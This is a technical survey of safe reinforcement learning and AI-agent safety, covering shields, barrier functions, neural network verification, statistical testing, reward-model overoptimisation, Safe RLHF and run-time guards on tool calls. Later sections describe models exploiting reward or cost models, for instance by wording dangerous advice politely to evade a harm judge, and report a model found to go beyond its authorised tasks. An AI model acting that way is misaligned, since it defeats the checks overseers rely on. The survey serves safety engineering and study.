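| Measurements | Lower bound on braking | Stopping distance assumed |
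|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m/s² | 2.00 m |
| 25 | 1.31 m/s² | 1.53 m |
| 100 | 1.40 m/s² | 1.42 m |

The true stopping distance is 1.33 m, so the shield remains cautious but allows the cart closer to the zone.

An agent could bias these statistics by keeping only the measurements that make its brakes look strong. Feng and colleagues therefore make it decide how to combine measurements without seeing their values, and don't let it use the same measurement in two control cycles. Each statistical update uses up part of a fixed total probability of error. Once none is left, the bounds stop improving, but the guarantee still holds.

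The method can also handle a quantity that varies from place to place, such as the slope of a track. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre and was 0.1 m/s² at a point 20 m back, it is at most 0.3 m/s² at the current position. This bound needs a further margin for measurement noise.

The experiments compared this adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield, using three random seeds. In the two train tasks with varying tracks, either the slope changes quickly relative to the sensor noise or the noise is relatively large.

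| Task | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train, quickly changing slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

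Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times on average in testing. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it couldn't use what it saw to relax the restrictions, and it never learned the task.

Shielding took up less than 15% of training time, but the four case studies required proving 32 statements beforehand. The software could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

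The guarantee assumes that the model fits the real environment for some values within the starting bounds, and that the measurement errors have the stated distribution. These assumptions are easier to check than those of a Gaussian process, since warehouse staff can test whether the brakes ever deliver less than 1 m/s². But they can still be false. For example, if the brakes weaken as they heat up but the model treats their strength as constant, measurements from cold brakes produce a bound that is too high.

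### How filters fail in use

Sometimes no safe correction exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies quadratic programmes that have no solution because the safety condition conflicts with the machine's physical limits. A cart moving at 2 m/s with 0.8 m left needs to brake at 2.5 m/s², which is impossible if its brakes deliver only 2 m/s². The solver then reports that the problem is infeasible. If the software instead cuts the command to the strongest available braking, the failure shows up as a control held at its limit while h continues to fall. For linear systems with linear safety functions, the paper gives tests that identify where a solution exists. Designers still need a fallback, such as full braking and an alarm, for other states.

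A learned barrier function can be wrong between the states where designers checked it. Ten thousand sample states in four dimensions form a grid with only ten points along each side. The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh might hold at every grid point and fail between them, unless someone proves that it holds everywhere. To detect this in use, designers can log h and look for steps where it fell faster than the condition allows, even though the filter had approved the action. A wrong model of the machine produces the same fast drop, so they should also compare the predicted next state with the actual one. A learned h may also be positive in a state that is already unsafe, and only a separate record of violations would reveal that error.

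Sensor errors are harder to see because the filter's records may look normal. Suppose the cart's sensor overstates braking by 0.3 m/s². After 100 measurements, the adaptive bound settles at about 1.7 m/s², although the cart's true braking is 1.5 m/s². More measurements would tighten the bound without making it more accurate, because the method allows for random noise but not for a constant bias. Stopping distances measured independently against marks on the floor would reveal the bias, because they would regularly be longer than the filter calculates.

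A filter can also leave the system stuck. If a pillar stands directly between the cart and its destination, the safe action nearest to driving forward may be to stop. The policy will then propose driving forward again at the next step, and the filter will keep the cart stopped. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and trajectories that grow without limit.

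Finally, the agent may come to rely on the filter. At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli's policies were still unsafe without the shield, even though practice runs inside the model ended at the first unsafe step, with no further reward. Feng and colleagues recorded the agent's proposed action even when the shield had carried out a different one. The agent then has little reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, as with a discrete shield that gives both actions the same reward. A rate of corrections that doesn't fall as training continues suggests that the agent is relying on the filter. Designers can confirm this by running the policy in a simulator with the filter off and counting the violations.

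## Verifying and testing a trained policy

When designers run a policy in a simulator and count its violations, they learn only about the runs they tried. To judge the policy as a whole, they need to keep four questions apart:

1. Does the network ever choose a forbidden action for any input in a given set?
2. Can the policy ever reach a bad state when it acts in its environment?
3. How probable is a bad state?
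4. What does a finite number of test runs show about that probability?

The answers can differ. Even if the cart's network never chooses to cross while the sensors report someone within 3 m, the cart could still touch a person who steps into the zone after the cart has entered.

### Checking every input to a network

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a neuron is either on or off. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find.

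Suppose a small network for the cart takes the distance d to the nearest person, from 0 to 3 m, and has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 2)

Its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1.2, the score for crossing minus the score for the detour, so the cart crosses if y is above zero. The designers want to prove that it never crosses with someone within 3 m. There are four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Distances | y | Highest y |
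|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 m | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| On | Off | 1 to 2 m | d − 2.2 | −0.2 |
| On | On | 2 to 3 m | 1.8 − d | −0.2 |
| Off | On | None | | |

The output never rises above −0.2, so the rule holds. If the constant were −0.9 instead of −1.2, the output at 2 m would be 0.1, and a solver would return d = 2 as a counterexample. The cart would then cross only when the nearest person was between 1.9 and 2.1 m away. Ten random test distances would miss that range half the time.

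With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. The crudest bound treats each neuron separately. Since h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, y is at most 0.8, which is too high for the proof. A tighter bound uses straight lines. Between 0 and 3 m, h₁ is at most 2d/3 and h₂ is at least (d − 2)/3, so y is at most 0.13. That is still too high, so the solver splits the problem on the first neuron. If h₁ is off, y is −1.2. If it is on, h₁ is exactly d − 1 and h₂ is at least (d − 2)/2, so y is at most −0.2. These two cases complete the proof. Alternating between splitting and bounding in this way is called "branch and bound".

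### From Reluplex to current tools

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied a related method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had compressed a lookup table of more than 2 GB into 45 networks that took up less than 3 MB. Each network took five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scored five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Each had 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier verification tools could handle only about 20.

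Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these mismatches as it goes, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it several times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to resolve the mismatches in the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Six held on every network they tested, including two that forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Two were false on at least one network. For another, the check timed out on the only network they tried. The last property held on 41 networks, and the check timed out on four more. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total.

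Current tools can check whether a network satisfies a property in seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten properties, which make 186 combinations of property and network. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, finding that 139 held and 47 did not. They took between about 1 and 6 seconds on each of the first 42 combinations in the results. The hardware had also improved, since all three tools used graphics processors.

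The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the network's properties, which concerned small changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 problems in a set chosen partly for difficulty, although those networks were far smaller. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty because a solver has to split only on neurons that can switch on or off within the input set. A smaller input set can leave fewer of these neurons, which makes a large network easier to check.

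Verification tools also make mistakes. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the organisers marked one of its answers incorrect. Another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 incorrect answers, a count that includes reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the input through the network, but a false claim that a property holds is harder to catch. On one set of 200 problems, a tool called ACT claimed that every property held, while no other tool could prove more than 123. The set's creators had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so ACT may have been better than the other tools, or it may have been wrong. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs of the properties they claim hold.

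Rounding is another source of error. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the accumulated error don't guarantee a correct answer. Rounding is unlikely to matter when the margin is 0.2, as in the cart's network, but it could matter when the margin is 0.0000001.

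### Following the policy through its environment

To check whether a policy can reach a bad state, designers have to combine its network with a model of how the environment responds. Reachability tools start with a set of possible states, calculate every action the network could choose in those states, and then calculate every state that could follow. They repeat this for each step. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the policy is safe for the number of steps calculated.

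The sets are usually larger than they need to be, and the excess can grow. Suppose the cart is 0.9 to 1.1 m from the edge of the work zone, and its network makes it cover half the remaining distance at each step. It never reaches the edge. But if a tool treats the distance and the movement as two unrelated ranges, it also includes combinations that can't occur, such as a short distance with a long movement:

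| Step | True distance to the edge | Distance according to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 m | 0.90 to 1.10 m |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 m | 0.35 to 0.65 m |
| 2 | 0.23 to 0.28 m | 0.03 to 0.48 m |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.14 m | −0.21 to 0.46 m |

By the third step, the tool can't rule out that the cart has entered the zone. Better tools track how the action depends on the state, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces.

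*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control tasks. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables would reach its target altitude and stay there within a five-second period. The quadrotor's controller had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. CORA could neither prove nor disprove that a spacecraft-docking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, would stay within its speed limit for 40 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets of possible states grew too large to be useful.

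How designers train a policy affects how easily they can verify it. In one navigation task, a robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states.

Designers should also check which starting states a result covers. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, CORA succeeded only after its team shrank the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original set.

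### Computing the probability of a bad state

In a random environment, a bad state may be possible but very unlikely. Designers can calculate the probability of reaching it if they have an MDP with known transition probabilities. A fixed policy sets the action in every state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines what happens next.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC builds this chain. COOL-MC looks up the policy's action in the starting state and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of reaching a bad state by solving equations for the whole chain, so the result has no sampling error.

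Suppose that at each step in the work zone, the cart leaves safely with probability 0.72, touches someone with probability 0.08 and stalls with probability 0.2. A stalled cart faces the same chances at the next step, so the risk p of a crossing satisfies

p = 0.08 + 0.2p

which gives p = 0.1. If the network crosses only with urgent loads, and one load in ten is urgent, the risk per trip is 0.01.

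Storm can also calculate the lowest risk that any policy could achieve, which helps designers interpret a bad result. The cart's lowest possible risk is zero, because it can always take the detour. If the lowest risk were 0.02, no trained policy could meet a limit of 0.01, and the designers would have to change the warehouse or the limit.

A model limited to the actions one policy chooses is smaller than a model of every possible action, but it can still have too many reachable states to verify. A cart that steers by camera, for example, would need a simplified model with far fewer states. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies this method to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies for treating sepsis.

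### Training a certificate

A reachability proof for five seconds doesn't cover the sixth. For a rule that must always hold, designers can look for a certificate. The barrier functions that filters use to correct actions can serve this purpose too. To prove that a policy is safe without a filter, a barrier function B has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is below zero in every unsafe state.
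- If B is zero or more now, it is still zero or more after the policy's next action.

Together these imply that the policy never reaches an unsafe state. Designers can train a neural network to act as B:

1. Train B on sampled states, penalising it wherever it breaks a condition.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole state space for a state where a condition fails.
3. If there is one, add it and similar states to the training data and retrain B, the policy or both.
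4. Stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

Suppose the cart travels at up to 2 m/s, acts every 0.1 seconds, and brakes fully at 2 m/s² once it is within 1.2 m of the zone. Let D be its distance from the zone and v its speed. Training might first produce B = D − 0.4v. At 0.9 m and 2 m/s, B is 0.1. One step later the cart is at 0.71 m and 1.8 m/s, so B is −0.01, and the third condition fails. Retraining with this counterexample in the data might produce a function close to D − v²/4, the one the cart's filter used. Braking doesn't change this value, and the cart starts braking before it can fall below zero, so the verifier finds no further counterexample.

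The loop may never finish, because the policy may be unsafe or the network may be too simple to represent a valid certificate. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

The 2026 verification competition included 12 certificates of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 and found half of them invalid. The set pairs certificates from initial training with versions that were trained further, so presumably the initial ones failed. Two tools also settled all 80 problems about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, proving 68 properties and finding violations of the other 12. These networks had at most a few thousand parameters, so the results don't show that the method would work for a cart that steers by camera.

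### When the model or the property is wrong

The value of a proof about a network depends on the property that the designers wrote down. One of the ACAS Xu properties was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option. Katz and colleagues found that this was false for 35 networks. On closer examination, the networks were behaving acceptably, because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property hadn't allowed for this.

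The solver's counterexamples revealed that mistake, but no counterexample will reveal that a property is too weak. If the cart needs 4 m to avoid a running person, the solver can prove that it never crosses with someone within 3 m, and people will still be at risk. The proof also covers only the distance that the network receives, so the cart may still cross when someone is 2 m away if the sensor reports 5 m.

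Reachability proofs also depend on the model of the environment. In one task from Sasaki and colleagues, two aircraft are on course for a near collision. Every second, a network recommends whether to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses from a small range of accelerations. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that it stays clear over ten steps if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. If the pilot chooses the worst one, CORA finds a violation, which a proof that modelled only the middle acceleration would miss.

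A certificate can fail in the same way, just as the cart's filter did when a heavy load weakened its brakes.

A calculated probability depends on the numbers in the model as well as the list of possible transitions. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* takes its probabilities from hospital records of 2001 to 2012 and warns that the results may not transfer to present practice. One precaution is to use ranges instead of single numbers. Storm supports this, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. If the cart's contact rate per crossing could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, a policy that crosses on one trip in ten has a risk of 0.006 to 0.014 per trip, so the designers can't claim that it meets the limit of 0.01.

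### How many test runs are enough

Tests on the real warehouse floor don't need a model of it, so they can reveal errors that a proof based on a model would miss. But they can only put an upper limit on the probability of harm, not rule harm out.

Suppose the designers want to show with 95% confidence that the cart causes a contact on at most one trip in 100. If the true rate were 0.01, the chance of n trips without a contact would be 0.99ⁿ. They need this to be at most 0.05:

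n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So they need 299 trips without a contact. They would need 2,995 for a limit of one in 1,000, and about three million for one in a million. Earlier certification work for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures in those encounters, the failure rate could still have been two in a million.

A test that allows no contacts will often reject a good policy. The table shows longer tests with the same 95% confidence, and how often each would accept a cart that crosses on one trip in 50 and so has a true rate of 0.002:

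| Contacts allowed | Trips needed | Chance that the good policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The designers must choose a row before the test starts. If they plan 299 trips, see one contact and then extend the test to 473 trips, a policy exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and that the test conditions match those in which the cart will work. If all 299 trips took place at night, they would show little about the day shift. The result applies only to the policy tested. Retraining the cart, even with the same settings, produces a different policy, which needs a new test.

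### Finding rare failures

Random trips are an inefficient way to find a rare failure. In a simulator, designers can instead search for one by adjusting the conditions to make the outcome worse. For the cart, they might vary its load and the moment when a person steps out, and look for the combination that brings the cart closest to the person. The closest distance is a better guide than whether they touched, because it shows whether the search is getting nearer to a collision.

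Such searches can work well, but they also miss failures. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, spreads test inputs evenly over the permitted range and then searches around the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations in the ACAS Xu set, where the networks have five inputs, but only 203 of 662 in a set of text classifiers with 30 inputs. Ladner and colleagues also describe a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, in which a simple tool using a standard gradient search found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

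A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen. Importance sampling estimates the frequency. Designers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability of the events in reality / probability of the events in the simulator

Suppose a person steps in front of the cart on one trip in 1,000, and the cart fails to stop one time in ten. The true contact rate is then 0.0001. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, the designers would expect one contact, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. If they make a person step out on half the trips, they can expect 500 contacts. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

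500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

with a typical error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million trips to be as accurate.

The method depends on knowing how often the dangerous events really happen. If people step out twice as often as the designers think, the true contact rate is double the estimate. The method also misses any cause of harm that the simulator leaves out, such as a forklift that hits the cart from behind. On long runs with many altered events, the weights are multiplied together, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the result.

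### What to report

Most benchmarks use the average cost per run, which can hide severe violations. If one cart brushes against someone on ten trips in 1,000, and another hits ten people on one trip in 1,000, both average 0.01 contacts per trip. CPO's average cost hid much worse episodes in the same way.

A report on a trained policy should therefore include at least four things. For a cart that passed the 628-trip test, it might look like this:

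| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Violations during training | 400 contacts in 40,000 trips, all in a simulator |
| Rate per run, with an upper bound | 1 contact in 628 trips, 95% upper bound 0.0075 per trip |
| Worst run | 1 contact, at 1.8 m/s |
| Results under changed conditions | With heavy loads, 9 contacts in 628 trips, 95% upper bound 0.025 |

Training violations matter most when people or equipment were at risk, so the report should make clear where training took place. It should also give the number of runs alongside both the violation rate and the worst run. "No violations" could describe ten runs or ten thousand, and a disaster that happens on one run in 1,000 has a 53% chance of not appearing in 628 runs.

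To test the policy under changed conditions, designers can vary one thing at a time, such as the load, the number of staff or the camera image quality. If the cart normally runs with a shield, the report should also include simulated results with the shield off. In the example, the cart meets its limit of 0.01 with ordinary loads, but its observed rate is 0.014 with heavy ones. The warehouse could keep heavy loads off this cart, or make it take the detour whenever it carries one.

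## Enforcing prohibitions on language models and agents that use tools

Suppose the warehouse adds an assistant that answers questions from staff and sends out the carts. It runs on a language model, a neural network that writes text in small pieces called tokens. To send out a cart, the assistant writes a tool call, such as dispatch(cart 7, detour), which other software carries out. The designers want to stop the assistant from giving dangerous advice and from sending carts across the work zone.

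In the usual training setup, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the prohibited ones for an action mask. There is also no formula for how good a response is, so the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. A second learned model often classifies responses as allowed or prohibited.

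To train a reward model, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, and training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

probability that people prefer the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. That wouldn't change how the model ranks responses, but it could change which ones exceed a fixed limit set by designers.

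### Over-optimising a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Like any agent that maximises an estimate, the language model tends to favour responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They used the labelled pairs to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

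They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: x(α − βx)

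reinforcement learning: x(α − β ln x)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the curve gives:

| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
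| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at n = 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Many RLHF systems subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

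Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to responses that differ from those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might favour length even when an answer is already far too long. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, the true score would keep rising by half as much as the proxy score.

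This is estimation error, which more comparisons reduce. The experiment doesn't include the misspecification that arises when people's labels differ from what they actually want, for example when they prefer an answer that only looks correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

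Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows designers to optimise. In their model, the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true score ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons can only help the policy pick the best of the responses they cover, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising once K reaches 8.7, at a gain of 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this only to 4.7σ.

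Real reward models can also generalise to responses that nobody compared, which this theory doesn't allow for. Still, when Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

These curves describe average quality, so they can't show whether a rare prohibited response has become more common. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, the same bound that applies to the sampling version of a quantilizer. If the original model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, picking the best of 147 could raise the rate to about 1.5%, even though average quality is at its peak.

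### Separate models for reward and harm

A single reward model has to trade off helpfulness against harm in one number, as a penalty does. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers first recorded whether each response was safe in all of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, whose score should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

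Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score zero or less on cost. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + margin ≤ 0

The designers choose the margin. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, as in other constrained problems.

A limit on the average cost is looser here than it was for the cart, because harmless responses have negative costs that can offset the costs of harmful ones. Nine responses that score −2 and one that scores +10 average −0.8, so a model that gives harmful advice one time in ten could meet the limit. Contacts on one of the cart's trips can't be offset by another trip, because no trip has fewer than zero.

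Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness also rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to the final model winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

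They also tried subtracting the cost with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the weights in between did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

Several later methods keep the separate reward and cost models but change the training. *Safe RLHF-V (2025)* extends the training to models that take images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF (2025)* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (2026)* leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model generates text. The same paper also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

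### Training with a high-confidence test

None of this shows how likely a trained model is to exceed its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian test described earlier to the cost model's scores, in a method called HC-RLHF. The method provably has at most a probability δ of releasing a model whose average cost score exceeds the limit τ. It uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average. If cost scores have a standard deviation of 5, a test on 4,000 prompts with δ = 0.1 adds a margin of about 0.1 to the measured average. To make passing more likely, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost during training.

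The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The second assumption could easily fail, because users may learn to reword requests that the model refuses.

In one experiment with δ = 0.1, none of 30 training runs released a model that exceeded the limit. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is weaker. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would catch an unsafe model.

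A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run each. Both met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

### A guarantee about the judge's verdict

The theorem concerns the cost model's scores. To see what it implies about real harm, imagine that every response also has a true cost on the same scale. Then

average true cost = average cost score + average of (true cost − cost score)

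The safety test bounds only the first term. The second term is the cost model's average error on the trained model's responses. Testing on more prompts wouldn't reveal this error if the same cost model scored all the responses.

That error can be large. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 85% of test responses correctly. If a judge misclassified 15% of 530 harmful responses and 15% of 470 harmless ones, it would pass about 80 harmful responses and 400 harmless ones. Discarding everything it flagged would leave about 480 responses, 17% of them harmful, although the judge had classified them all as harmless.

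The model that Dai and colleagues trained did much better than this, presumably because training changes what a model writes instead of only filtering it, and because they updated the cost model with new responses in each round. The 2.45% figure is good evidence because people counted the harmful responses. But training could also make the cost model's errors more common. If the cost model underrates politely worded dangerous advice, the language model can lower its cost by wording such advice politely.

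HC-RLHF's limit also may not separate harmful responses from harmless ones. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the dividing line at zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the true line could be at −3. A model whose responses all scored −1 would then pass a test with τ = 0, even though every response was harmful.

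Neither problem would show up in the results of the 30 training runs, because the same cost model judged them. As a partial check, GPT-4 compared how a model trained with HC-RLHF and one trained with Safe RLHF responded to 100 prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. GPT-4 is also a learned judge, but it is less likely to share the cost model's errors.

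Designers can get closer to a guarantee about harm by having people label a random sample of responses and applying the same test as for the cart's trips. In that test, 299 trips without a violation support a limit of 1% on the violation rate. The sampled responses must come from the final model, since a cost model that was accurate on earlier responses may be wrong about new ones.

### Checking tool calls at run time

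A tool call can take effect before anyone reads it, but a run-time check can block a prohibited call whatever the model learned in training. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it could go beyond its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such checks. A rule that keeps carts out of the work zone might look like this:

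```
rule @no_crossing
trigger dispatch
check route_enters_work_zone
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a short function, written by the designers, that returns true or false. If a rule has several checks, all must be true for it to apply. AgentSpec can intervene before the agent carries out an action, after it receives the result, and when it finishes the task. When a rule applies, there are four possible responses:

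- Stop the agent.
- Ask the user whether to continue.
- Carry out an action that the designers chose in advance.
- Tell the language model which rule it broke and have it plan another action.

In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member.

These rules resemble a post-shield, but AgentSpec doesn't calculate a safe region. So the assistant could close the detour for cleaning, which no rule forbids, and then have no permitted route for an urgent delivery. To prevent this, the designers have to foresee it and write another rule.

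Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs computer code, using 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, none of the 58 programs contained the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Because every instruction was risky, the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, which probably improved the results.

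For an agent that controls a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories but also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every breach of traffic law.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code, but they identified only 71% of the robot's hazards and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Designers can therefore use a language model to draft rules, but they need to test the rules before relying on them.

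### Weighing rules from policy documents

Some prohibitions are spread across long regulations or company handbooks. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to extract them and translate them into temporal logic. The method then works as follows:

1. Revise the rules to make them more specific, and merge duplicates.
2. Group the rules by the kind of action they govern, such as deleting data or buying a product.
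3. Learn a weight for each rule from real or simulated data.
4. When the agent proposes an action, retrieve the relevant rules and use software tools and language models to decide which of their conditions are true.
5. Calculate a probability for taking the action and one for not taking it. Allow the action if the first minus the second is at least a threshold ε.

Each probability is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules that would be satisfied. Suppose sending a cart across the zone breaks one rule with a weight of 2, and holding it back breaks none. Sending the cart then has a probability of 0.12, and holding it back has a probability of 0.88. The first minus the second is −0.76, so a threshold of −0.1 blocks the call. If training had given the rule a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the call would go ahead.

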